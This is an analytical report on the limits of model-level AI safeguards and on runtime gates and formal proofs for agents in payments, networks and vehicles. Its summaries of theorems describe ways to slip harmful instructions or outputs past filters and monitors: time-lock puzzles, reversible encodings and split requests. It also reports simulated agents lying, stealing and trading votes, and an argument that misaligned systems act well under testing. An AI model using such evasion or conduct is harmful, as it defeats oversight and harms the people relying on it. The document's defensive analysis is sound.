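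Akkil and colleagues summarise the result as covering any behaviour with a positive probability, but this omits the condition that the bad text stays recognisable. If the first sentence of a prompt multiplied the odds of the behaviour by *e*, and each later sentence raised the logarithm of the odds by half as much as the one before, odds that started at one in a million would never pass about one in 135,000, however long the prompt. Measurement is needed to establish whether a given behaviour in a current model meets the condition.

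### Judging what an output means

A company that cannot rely on the model to refuse can inspect the model's output. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why inspection has limits.

The impossibility theorems start from undecidability. A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. For example, a program that performs a long calculation and then deletes a customer's files is harmful only if the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will finish, so none can tell for every program whether it is harmful. Rice's theorem extends this to any non-trivial question about what programs compute. A filter therefore cannot correctly judge all the code a model might write.

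Glukhov and colleagues concede that the undecidability result does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and output length. They therefore prove a second result for outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code and that the recipient may know how to decode it. Any permitted text could then stand for a forbidden one, so a filter that sees only the output must allow everything or nothing. This second result does not cover filters that also see the user's request, though the undecidability result does.

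The third reason is that a user can request several harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them afterwards, without using codes. The filter classifies each piece correctly but never receives the whole. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, this works only if the user knows how the pieces fit together. For example, a model that will print every letter of the alphabet has in a sense supplied every forbidden text, but a user would already need to know the text to assemble it from the letters.

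They conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and control what each component may access. Their proposed framework assigns a level of trust to every user, model and tool, and a tool carries out instructions only from a source at its own level or above. This is close to Emergence AI's recommendation of limits outside the model.

### Filters weaker than the model

Filters usually have to use less computation than the model they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that a capable enough model can exploit this difference. The paper's main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to create, but solving one takes a set amount of computation that using more machines can't speed up.

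The proof uses a prompt with a harmful instruction hidden behind a puzzle. Anyone writing a prompt makes many arbitrary choices of wording. In this prompt, those choices encode the instruction in encrypted form, which looks just as arbitrary, so the prompt reads like an innocent one. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot detect that an instruction is there.

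The theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts that defeat every such filter. It does not show that the model a company uses is one of these. An ordinary model does not search its prompts for puzzles and solve them, and Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived. They reply that weaknesses that first looked artificial have often led to real attacks, and that a company without access to a model's internals cannot rule out such behaviour. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a filter as powerful as the model fails.

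Their theorem on filtering outputs is more artificial. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) point out that its proof changes the definition of harm as well as the model. The altered model hides a secret message in its answer, and the altered judge labels the answer harmful because it detects the message. Villa and colleagues add that this contradicts their own basic requirement that a system should behave as expected when nobody is attacking it. The theorem shows that harm can in principle be invisible to a filter, but it gives little idea of how often a model trained for ordinary work would produce such harm.

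Ball and colleagues argue that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement, so judgement has to be part of the model. This conclusion is in tension with Emergence AI's use of their paper, because it is a reason to work harder on the model itself. A runtime gate is compatible with their view only because it is not meant to judge whether an action is wise or kind.

### What the theorems leave out

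None of the three papers covers safeguards that work on a model's internal activity. Wolf and colleagues consider only training and prompts, and recommend research on methods that steer the model's internal states while it runs. Glukhov and colleagues set aside methods that read those states, and the filters that Ball and colleagues study have no access to them while running. OpenAI's activation classifiers therefore fall outside all three results, but they are model-level safeguards by any ordinary definition, so Nitta's phrase "no amount of model-level guardrails" includes them.

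Such methods can still fail. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which steers a model away from internal states associated with unsafe text, explicitly offers no worst-case guarantee. Its training data are finite, and a state that looks safe can still lead to unsafe words. The paper still describes the approach as strong enough to be useful in deployed systems.

Together, the three results give good reason to doubt that any general method will work for every model, but they do not prove that each particular combination of training and filtering must fail. A filter might detect a prompt that works on the model alone, and Ball and colleagues built the model that defeats the filter specifically to do so.

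In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) try to close this gap. They argue that training usually makes harmful outputs less likely without reducing their probability to zero, and that a filter with limited computing power may miss some of those that remain. They then tested several kinds of filter on existing models. The rate of harmful outputs fell with more filtering but levelled off above zero in every case. However, they identified harmful outputs by keywords, which can flag harmless text and miss harmful text. Some of the remaining measured harm may therefore be measurement error, and better filters might lower the rest.

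Undecidability for arbitrary AI systems also does not rule out building particular systems that can be checked. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. But they argue that developers could build models from operations they have already proved to be aligned, and require every model to finish in a limited number of steps. Today's large language models are not built this way, so the proposal does not help a bank buying one now, but it counts against the claim that safeguards inside a model must fail however good they become.

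### Attackers and drift

Emergence AI worries mainly about agents that change over long runs. These theorems assume an adversary who supplies prompts to produce bad behaviour, whereas nobody was attacking the agents in the first simulation. Akkil and colleagues write that the literature predicts failures of prompt instructions under "long-horizon pressure, drift, or adversarial context", but the theorems directly support only the prediction about adversarial context.

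In the mixture model, sentences typical of the well-behaved source raise the odds of that source, so a longer text doesn't generally favour the ill-behaved one. In their analysis of conversations, Wolf and colleagues find that the model's own good replies counteract the attacker's text, so the attacker has to write more. An agent with a week of good behaviour in its context should therefore be more likely to keep behaving well.

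The same mathematics could explain normative drift. If an agent's neighbours keep writing about revenge and arson, their messages could shift the odds towards the ill-behaved source without anyone intending it. This mechanism is plausible, and researchers could test it by measuring how those messages change a model's probabilities, but Akkil and colleagues report no such test.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that a highly capable system with the wrong goals will look for gaps in its constraints, so that every deployment comes to resemble an attack. It adds that such a system might behave well during testing. If a model were working against its operator, average performance would be a poor guide to safety. But the argument assumes that training has already failed, so it cannot establish that training must fail.

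### Guarantees and error rates

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) explains why undecidability is not enough to determine how often a safeguard fails or how serious each failure is, both of which a company needs to know. The paper considers a model that can produce any finite text. For such a model, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. If no algorithm can, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and any filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

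Undecidability sets no minimum error rate for a filter on a model's outputs, because even infinitely many mistakes can be rare. For any error rate above zero, such as one in ten million, some finite list of texts accounts for all but that share of what the model writes in ordinary use. A filter that passed only the permitted texts on the list would let nothing forbidden through and would wrongly block at most one output in ten million. Nobody could compile this list in practice, because it would be enormous and someone would have to classify every entry correctly, but the proof only requires that the list exist.

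Amer and colleagues also show why a low average error may not be enough. The expected loss per use is at least the share of uses that come from attackers, times their chance of success, times the loss from each success. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 requests a day, one in 10,000 comes from an attacker, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs the company $1 million. The company should expect to lose at least $1 million a day, even if the safeguard makes no mistakes on ordinary requests.

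Better training and filters reduce attackers' chance of success, while a gate can reduce the loss when an attack succeeds. A daily spending limit like the one in the payments example would cap the company's payment losses at $10,000 a day. This is a strong argument for putting a gate around an agent that strangers can reach, and it holds even if model-level safeguards partly work. Better training and a cheap filter might make more sense for an agent that only processes internal records, where attackers are few and losses are small.

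Banks already depend on protections that have no absolute guarantee. Nobody has proved unconditionally that the encryption behind online payments is secure, and the theorem of Ball and colleagues itself relies on cryptographic assumptions. People trust encryption because decades of attacks have failed to break it. Language models have no comparable record, so a cautious bank should ask for more evidence before trusting one, but the lack of a proof is not by itself a reason to reject a safeguard.

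### Whether the same limits apply to runtime gates

Gates are also software that approves or blocks what an agent produces, so the theorems might seem to limit them too. Amer and colleagues prove a parallel result for monitors that watch a program's actions and can stop it. A monitor can stop every forbidden sequence of actions without stopping any permitted one exactly when an algorithm can decide which sequences are forbidden.

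The payments gate easily meets this condition, since it only compares numbers and looks up names. No algorithm can read an arbitrary program and always tell whether it will ever attempt a forbidden payment. The gate avoids this problem by checking each payment when the program requests it. The puzzles of Ball and colleagues don't help an attacker exceed the limit either, as long as every payment goes through the gate.

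The difficulty returns when the harm lies in what a text means, as with a deceptive email. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor does no better than a filter at enforcing an undecidable rule about delivered text. If the gate uses a classifier, the gate's guarantee depends on that classifier. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theory of runtime guardrails for agents, makes this dependence explicit. The safety it calls "certified" is either relative to fixed judgements that the guardrail takes as given, or a bound on risk under stated statistical assumptions. The paper does not claim "universal semantic safety".

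Harm can also come from a series of permitted calls. If the payments agent could update suppliers' bank details as well as pay approved suppliers, each action might be allowed, yet together they could send money to a stranger. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a similar case with two harmless tools, one that queries a database and one that manages projects on GitHub, an outside code-hosting site. Its policy allows each tool alone but blocks using them in sequence when that would send database records to GitHub.

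A gate can enforce a rule like this by keeping a record of the data the agent has handled, as do Tether and the system in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026). Enforcing the rule also blocks some legitimate combinations, so a company has to choose between a stricter policy and a more useful agent.

Such records cover only what passes through the gate. Glukhov and colleagues mention a loophole from Isaac Asimov's fiction: several robots each perform an apparently innocent act and together poison someone. A separate gate for each robot would have allowed every step. A shared gate could stop the sequence, but only if someone had thought to forbid it.

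The theorems also give no reason to prefer a verified guardrail to an ordinary gate. Both avoid undecidability in the same way, by checking conditions that a computer can evaluate. The case for a proof still rests on programming mistakes, and Ball and colleagues give an example of one when defending the relevance of contrived attacks. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million through a flaw in an Ethereum smart contract, a program that holds money and pays it out under fixed rules. Every condition the program checked was decidable, but it sent the money before updating its record of what it owed, so the thief could withdraw the same balance repeatedly.

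## Can the rules for finance and telecoms be written down and proved?

A proof could have caught the flaw in the Ethereum contract, because someone could have checked its code against a precise rule. A bank or phone company that wants this protection for its agents has to state its rules precisely, make sure the proof covers the software it actually runs, and pay for the work. The cost fell sharply in 2026, but the other two problems have changed much less.

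### Which of the simulated harms a gate could have stopped

The Emergence World logs are a useful sample of harms because Akkil and colleagues recorded how each harm happened. A gate can stop a harm only if an agent causes it through a tool call that the gate can detect as forbidden.

| Harm in the five towns | How it happened | What a gate could have done |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,220 punches, thefts and fires | Three dedicated tools | Blocked all of them |
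| Threats | A dedicated tool, or ordinary speech | Blocked the tool but not the speech |
| 39 confirmed lies | Ordinary speech | Nothing |
| Two confirmed vote trades | Votes, and in one case credits | Blocked some, along with honest payments |
| 27 deaths | Energy ran out, or the town voted to remove the agent | Blocked the votes, but not made an agent recharge |

The top row makes gates look more effective than they would be in a company, because the designers gave every crime its own tool and a gate could recognise a theft by name. A company has no theft tool, so an agent that steals from it uses the ordinary payment tool. The payment is a theft because the owner of the money did not agree to it. The rule is still easy to state if agreement leaves a record: no money leaves an account unless its owner has signed the request.

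Of the 39 lies, 32 were false claims to have run out of credits. No gate can reliably check whether ordinary speech is true, but the designers could have required agents to request gifts through a form, with the software filling in the agent's balance from the ledger. An agent could still claim in conversation to have no credits, but its neighbours could ignore any request made without the form. Lenders do something similar when they order a credit report instead of asking applicants whether they pay their debts.

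Vote-buying is harder to classify. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two trades across all five towns. In one, two agents swapped votes, and in the other, the recipient gave back the credits. A gate could block payments to any agent that had just voted for the payer's proposal, but it would also block honest payments between the same two agents and would miss the vote swap.

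The ten GPT-5-mini agents never cast a vote, so none of them can have been killed by one. They ran out of energy because they did not recharge, and no list of forbidden actions would have prevented their deaths.

### Rules that forbid and rules that require

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties from liveness properties in 1977. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a day's payments exceeding $10,000. Every violation occurs at a specific moment, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the company paying every approved invoice. No finite record can show a violation, because the company might still pay later.

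Fred Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor whose only power is to stop a program can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad must never happen. A gate that refused every request would comply with all such rules but would be useless.

A deadline makes a requirement easier to check. "Pay every approved invoice within 30 days" is a safety property, because on day 31 the company can see whether the requirement was violated. But a gate that only refuses actions cannot prevent the violation. Some other software has to act, for instance by paying any approved invoice that the agent has left for 25 days. In the towns, the equivalent would have been a program that automatically recharged any agent that was low on energy and had credits.

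Handing the task to ordinary software also avoids a limitation of the proofs. Moon and Varshney's proof has to hold for every possible model, including one that repeats the same harmless action forever, so such a proof can establish that the agent never reads the wrong file, but not that it finishes its work.

The two kinds of rule can also conflict. Suppose 12 approved invoices of $1,000 arrive each day, and the daily cap lets the gate pay ten. By the end of day *d*, 12*d* invoices have arrived and the gate has paid 10*d*. Invoice number 1,800 arrives on day 150, and the gate pays it on day 180. Every invoice is eventually paid, so the liveness property holds, but suppliers who send invoices after day 150 wait more than 30 days. A verifier given both rules and the expected number of invoices would find the conflict before the company deployed the gate. If the company had written down only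 the cap, the proof would succeed, and the company would learn of the delays from suppliers' complaints.

### Payment rules

Much of a bank's rulebook consists of safety properties about records, which suits a gate. Spending caps and lists of approved payees are the simplest. Separation of duties, the rule that nobody may both set up and approve a payment, is nearly as simple. For every payment *x*:

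requester(*x*) ≠ approver(*x*), and neither of them added payee(*x*) to the approved list.

The gate can check this from its log, but the formula leaves out why the rule works, which is that two employees are less likely to be dishonest or mistaken together than one is alone. Two agents running on the same model satisfy the formula because they have different account names, but a forged invoice that fools one will probably fool the other. The company would need a further condition, such as approval by a person or by an agent running on a different model.

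An approved supplier can still send an invoice for goods it never delivered, and the payment will pass all of these checks. Accountants have an old remedy, the three-way match, which means paying an invoice only if it agrees with a purchase order and a delivery note. A gate can compute that too:

quantity invoiced ≤ quantity received, and price invoiced ≤ price ordered.

This makes the payment depend on whoever signs delivery notes in the warehouse, so a dishonest supplier now needs that person's help, but it doesn't prove that the goods arrived. A company can have its gate enforce more by recording more facts, but the gate's decisions are only as reliable as the people and sensors that supply those facts.

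Some financial rules are hard to formalize. Banks in the United States must report cash transactions above $10,000, and software can check that exactly. But it is also a crime to split a deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report. Three cash deposits of $4,000 in a week could be a crime or a shopkeeper's normal takings, depending on the depositor's purpose, which no record shows. A guardrail can flag the pattern, but a person has to judge the purpose.

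Mondex, a smart card that held electronic cash, is a good precedent for proving payment rules. The British bank NatWest developed it in the 1990s. *An Electronic Purse* (2000), by Susan Stepney, David Cooper and Jim Woodcock, sets out the specification and a proof that no transfer between cards creates money and that the system accounts for all money. The paying card deducts the amount before the receiving card adds it. If someone pulls out a card in between, the money is in neither balance, but the cards' logs show that it is missing. The two properties don't cover whether the shopkeeper handed over the goods. While working on the proof, the team found and corrected a flaw in the design of a secondary part of the protocol.

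### Network rules

Telecoms operators have rules even better suited to proof. A network consists largely of routers, and each router has a table that determines whether it forwards or drops a packet based on its header. An operator might require that no packet from a customer's network can reach the billing system, or that every mobile mast has a route to the emergency-call centre.

The header fields that such tables usually examine are two addresses, two port numbers and a protocol, which together take up 104 bits. That gives about 2 × 10³¹ combinations, but the tables are finite and each router follows its table exactly, so a solver can cover them all. If an agent manages the network, a gate could handle its changes in this way:

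1. The agent proposes a new configuration.
2. The gate works out the tables that every router would have under it, without touching the network.
3. A solver searches for a packet that would break a rule, such as one that travels from a customer to the billing system.
4. If the solver proves that no such packet exists, the gate applies the change. Otherwise it returns the packet to the agent as a counterexample.

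Cloud companies, whose networks are as large as those of many operators, have run checks of this kind for years. *Validating Datacenters at Scale* (Jayaraman, Bjørner et al., 2019) describes Microsoft's system for its Azure data centres. The system works out from the network's design how each router should forward traffic to each range of addresses, then checks the router's live forwarding table against the result. The design is regular enough that if every router passes its own check, traffic can reach its destination anywhere in the data centre, so engineers never have to analyse the entire network at once.

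These checks establish that a route exists, but not that it has enough capacity. A configuration could send all of a city's calls down one cable and still satisfy the rule about emergency calls. Operators would have to add rules about capacity, which depend on traffic forecasts.

A network's configuration can also be correct before and after a change but not during it. Suppose router A sends traffic to router B, and B sends it out to the internet. The new configuration reverses this, so that B sends traffic to A and A sends it out. If B switches first, for a moment each router sends every packet to the other, and nothing gets out. A proof about the two configurations would not cover that moment. Either the gate must also verify the order of the updates, or the operator must use an update method that avoids mixing the old and new configurations.

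### Translating plain language into formal rules

Router tables are already in a form a solver can use, but most company rules are in English, and somebody has to translate them. If a language model does it, the company needs to know how often the model's translations are wrong.

The benchmark *VERINA* (2025) includes the task of turning a description of a program into formal conditions in Lean. The best model tested wrote correct and complete conditions for only about half of the problems. Some of the errors were tiny. In one problem, a number *k* could be anything up to the count of distinct items in a list, but the model wrote "less than" instead of "at most", which ruled out a valid case. The same error in the payments gate would make it reject a payment of exactly $2,000.

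The best evidence for 2026 comes from Emergence AI's own researchers. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which Claude Opus 4.7 reads a programming problem in plain language, writes a formal specification in Dafny, writes a program and proves that the program meets the specification. They then ran the programs on tests the model had not seen.

| | Basic problems | Competition-style problems |
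|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Every component verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Verified but failed the hidden tests | 124 (11.5%) | 229 (14.8%) |

In more than one in nine cases, then, a program did the wrong thing even though Dafny had accepted a proof for every part of it. The obvious explanation is a wrong specification, but an error in the tests or in the system's translation of the verified code into Rust would produce the same result. Vempaty and colleagues do not separate these causes.

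A program could also pass the tests with a faulty specification. Of 1,316 competition-style programs that had a proof and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) passed further checks, including whether the specification accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Many of the others were probably correct programs whose specifications were too loose to guarantee correctness.

To illustrate the problem, Vempaty and colleagues use a program that should return the largest number in a list. The model writes a condition called `MaxCorrect`, but it requires only that the answer is not negative. A program that always returns 0 meets this condition, so Dafny accepts the proof even though the program gives the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7.

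A specification can also be missing. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier research system with the same model and found that Dafny accepted 99.1% of its programs on a standard set of problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no condition on their result, so Dafny had proved only basic properties, such as that the program finishes. The earlier researchers had not meant their system to do more, but a customer who sees "99.1% verified" may wrongly assume that Dafny also checked the programs' results.

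These were programming exercises, and a spending limit is simpler than most of them. But each exercise had one right answer and a set of tests, while company policies are often vague. "Payments over $2,000 need approval" leaves open whether the limit applies to an invoice or to a supplier, whether it includes tax, and how it applies to payments in euros. The finance director knows the answers but probably can't read Dafny well enough to check that the formal rule matches them.

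One sensible way round this is for the finance director to judge cases instead of formulas. Software can generate payments near the boundaries of the formal rule, such as a payment of exactly $2,000, two payments of $1,250 to one supplier, or a refund. The director marks each as allowed or forbidden, and any disagreement with the formula reveals a mistake in either the formula or the director's judgment. The method misses mistakes in cases that nobody thinks to generate. Emergence AI lists converting real-world specifications into machine-checkable form among the research areas of its Bengaluru laboratory, so the company does not treat the problem as solved.

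### From the proof to the running system

Even a correct rule with a correct proof can fail if the running software differs from what the proof describes. Engineers usually prove a rule for a simple model first, then prove that the real program refines the model, which means every step of the program matches some permitted step of the model. If the model never breaks the rule, the program can't either. AGENL, the hackathon project, has no such link between its theorems and its Python code.

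In some well-known systems, the proof is only partly linked to the code that runs. *AI is rewriting the world's software. Who checks the math?* lists Amazon's Cedar as a formally verified engine for access rules. Amazon proved Cedar's properties for a version written in Lean, but customers run a version written in Rust. Amazon's engineers run both versions on large numbers of random requests and look for differences. This is very good testing, but it doesn't prove that the Rust version has the same properties.

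Refinement still leaves a trusted base, the things that the proof takes for granted. For the payments gate, that includes:

- the processor and the operating system;
- the compiler, which turns the gate's code into machine instructions;
- the proof checker;
- the records, including the list of approved payees and the controls on who may edit it;
- the claim that no payment can bypass the gate.

Any of these can fail. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux operating system that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. It let a program with limited rights gain full control of the machine. An agent that exploited such a flaw could read the bank credentials directly from the gate's memory.

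Engineers can shrink the trusted base by proving things about the compiled program instead of its source code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof that covers a complete Linux program compiled for x86, the type of processor in most servers. A compiler bug can't undermine such a proof, because it is about the compiler's output. The method works for programs in any language, but it depends on an accurate mathematical description of the processor and of Linux.

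Network engineers have found such descriptions hard to get right. *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* (Fangdan Ye, Da Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes the system Alibaba uses to check changes to its global network before applying them. Routers from different manufacturers interpret the same configuration in different ways, some of them undocumented. The system therefore keeps comparing its predictions with the real network, and engineers correct its model of the network when the two disagree. A bank would be wise to check its gate in the same way, by comparing the recorded total with the bank statement every night.

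### Two payments at the same moment

The $10,000 limit in the payments example fails if the gate checks two requests before it updates the total. Suppose the day's total is $8,000 and two agents each request a payment of $1,500. The gate handles each request in two steps: it reads the total and checks the limit, then it records the new total and pays. If it checks both requests before recording either payment, both pass and the day's total reaches $11,000.

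| Step | Agent A's request | Agent B's request | Recorded total | Money sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $8,000, passes the check | | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| 2 | | Reads $8,000, passes the check | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| 3 | Records $9,500 and pays | | $9,500 | $9,500 |
| 4 | | Records $9,500 and pays | $9,500 | $11,000 |

The company has spent $11,000 despite a proved cap of $10,000. The recorded total never exceeded the cap, so an alarm based on that total would not have gone off. The gate would even allow another $500, because the recorded total is only $9,500.

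Two requests, each with a read and then a write, can interleave in six ways. The limit holds in the two orders where one request finishes before the other starts, and fails in the other four. Tests may miss the problem because on a fast machine the two steps are microseconds apart and requests seldom overlap. A model checker, a tool that explores every possible order of events, would find it immediately if the engineer described the read and the write as separate steps, but would miss it if the engineer described them as a single step.

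The standard fix is a lock, which makes the second request wait until the first has finished. The engineer can then prove a stronger invariant, that whenever a request is between its two steps, the total it has read is still the current total. Without the lock, A breaks this invariant at step 3 by changing the total that B has already read. The lock prevents such changes, so the original proof applies again. If the company runs copies of the gate on several servers, the lock has to be in the database they share, because a lock inside one copy doesn't block requests handled by the others.

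An ordinary gate can have the same lock. A proof adds assurance that nobody forgot the lock on a less-used route, such as refunds. It does so only if it accounts for simultaneous requests, so a buyer should ask whether it does.

### What proofs cost

For decades, cost was the main objection to formal verification. The classic example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that researchers in Australia finished verifying in 2009. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. CompCert, a verified C compiler, needed eight lines of proof per line of code, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

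In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* that AI was about to remove this obstacle. He wrote that proofs suit language models unusually well because a proof checker rejects any step a model makes up, and the model can then try again. Models were already fairly good at writing code with a proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, tested off-the-shelf models on 12,504 formal specifications. The models succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 27% in Lean.

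Within a year, Kleppmann's prediction looked right. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines. That is 900 times as many as seL4 needed.

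Other results show how little human work a proof can now take. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language to another and verified the translation. People did about two days of work on a task estimated to take 2.75 years by hand. On Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a set of mathematical problems that need machine-checked proofs, four models had reached 100% by the end of October, and three of them had listed costs of $0.56 to $2.70 per problem. The payments proof is much easier than most of these problems, so its cost is now negligible.

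On 6 October 2026, Emergence AI announced that it had taken first place on VeriSoftBench, a benchmark of 500 statements to prove, drawn from real software projects written in Lean (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The prover receives each statement with the definitions and earlier results it depends on, and must find a proof that Lean accepts. One sample task is to show that renaming the variables in an expression twice gives the same result as renaming them once with the two renamings combined. The task uses 16 definitions from the project, and the original proof is 726 characters long.

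The benchmark is a better guide to industrial work than mathematics problems, because a real proof depends on thousands of lines of other people's definitions. Scores were already high before Emergence AI's result. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* reports 94% on 100 of the tasks for its own prover, Aleph, against 65% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. But every task comes with the statement to prove, so while the result is good evidence that Emergence AI can find proofs, it doesn't show whether the company can write the right statement for a bank.

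### What cheap proofs do not fix

Anthropic's project could cover so many libraries partly because it needed very little specification. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs concern whether a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Nearly every program should meet that standard, so the researchers could apply one rule to all 239 entry points. The guarantee covers only inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical description of Linux and a RISC-V processor, so a company that compiled the same library for its x86 servers would need another proof.

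A payments gate can run without crashing and still pay the wrong person. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with this kind of error, in which software breaks the implicit rules of its own design. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. The negative payment in the payments example is one such bug, because it breaks a rule that nobody wrote down.

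Cheap proofs help a little in finding such rules. Engineers used to prove one property and stop because a proof took months. If a proof costs a dollar, they can try dozens of statements that ought to be true, such as that a refund never increases the day's allowance, or that the recorded total always equals the money sent. Each failed attempt exposes either a bug or a misunderstanding. But somebody who knows the business still has to decide which statements ought to be true, and Kleppmann expects this to become the main difficulty once proving is automatic.

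Easy proofs also weaken the argument for ordinary gates, because a company has little reason to go without a proof that takes almost no effort, even if it prevents only a rare mistake. That supports verified guardrails as good practice, but not the strong version of Emergence AI's claim, that a tested gate is inadequate.

### The sceptics' case

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes the general case against relying on proofs. It responds to ambitious programmes, such as that of Dalrymple and colleagues, that seek guarantees about an AI's effects on the world. Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, so it establishes something about a model, which may differ from the world. For the most serious dangers, such as an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, nobody can describe the relevant biology and human behaviour in enough detail, or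 measure the starting conditions well enough, to prove anything useful.

Dickson also doubts that AI will improve such models in time to matter. A buyer can recheck a proof about a physical system on a laptop, but someone has to inspect the system itself, repeatedly, to know that the proof applies to it.

Nora Ammann replied to Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann accepts that the guarantees are relative to a model, which Dalrymple and colleagues had said from the start, but argues that a model can be useful without being complete. An engineer can allow for what the model leaves out by assuming the worst within some range, as bridge designers do with wind. This is a fair answer for bridges, because engineers know roughly how strong the wind can get, but it is less convincing for biological weapons, where nobody knows what range to assume.

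Finance and telecoms are easier than either. Money in a bank account is an entry in a ledger and a packet header is a string of bits, so the rules govern things that are already symbolic. The model of the payments gate can match the ledger exactly, while no model of a virus can match the virus exactly. Dickson's argument applies again where the symbols stand for something outside the computer, such as a delivery of chairs, a customer's identity or a cable under a street.

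In 2026, AI models write proofs at a scale that few people expected in 2024. This resolves only part of Dickson's doubt about AI, which was mainly about descriptions of the world, and a better prover does not supply those. Vempaty and colleagues found failures in verified programs, which suggests that even short descriptions of small tasks are often wrong.

A bank that buys a verified guardrail can rerun the proof checker itself and use a cryptographic fingerprint to confirm that its servers run the program the vendor verified. Neither check would reveal that an engineer had given an agent its own copy of the bank credentials to fix an urgent problem. To find that out, someone has to keep inspecting the system for as long as it runs.

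## Do proofs hold for robots, drones and vehicles?

Nitta, speaking to Verdict, proposed the same remedy for payments and for moving machines. The gate can read ledger entries exactly, but it can only estimate the distances, speeds and human behaviour that matter to a moving machine. Engineers have long proved properties of moving machines, and some of their methods have been used in flight on real aircraft, but the proofs depend on models of physics and of people's behaviour.

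### What changes when an agent can move

A gate meant to stop a car from hitting whatever is ahead relies on a distance that software estimates from radar or camera data. Engineers can allow for errors by subtracting the largest likely error from every estimate. That works when a radar is off by a metre or two, but not when a camera misses a pedestrian.

Blocking a command is also not automatically safe when the agent controls a physical machine. When the payments gate blocks a request, the money stays in the account, but a car whose gate blocks every command keeps rolling. A humanoid robot that loses power in mid-step falls over. The gate therefore needs its own safe action and must start it early enough to work.

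How early depends on physics. A car that travels at speed *v*, takes *ρ* seconds to react and then brakes at a rate *b* needs this distance to stop:

*vρ* + *v*²/(2*b*)

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², needs 15 + 75 = 90 metres to stop. An engineer could prove that a gate which triggers the brakes 90 metres from a stationary obstacle always prevents a collision. On a wet road, the same car might brake at only 3 m/s² and need 15 + 150 = 165 metres. The proof is still correct, but it assumes braking at 6 m/s², so it does not apply to the wet road. If the gate triggers the brakes at 90 metres there, the car hits the obstacle at about 21 m/s (76 km/h).

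The engineer could always assume a wet road, but the car would leave 165 metres on dry days too and still be unsafe on ice. A better option is to check the assumption while driving. Ammann's programme at ARIA includes monitors that compare incoming observations with the mathematical model of the environment. A car that slowed less than expected under light braking could switch to the longer distance. This would not help if the wet patch began in the last 90 metres.

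### A simple controller that takes over

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then detected the impending crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce the standard way of protecting a machine from a controller that nobody can verify.

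In runtime assurance, a primary controller operates the machine while a monitor tracks the machine's state. If the machine gets too close to a limit, a simpler backup controller takes over or corrects the command. The primary controller was the pilot in the F-16, but it could be a language model in a delivery drone. In the version called the Simplex architecture, the monitor switches control completely from the primary controller to a verified backup.

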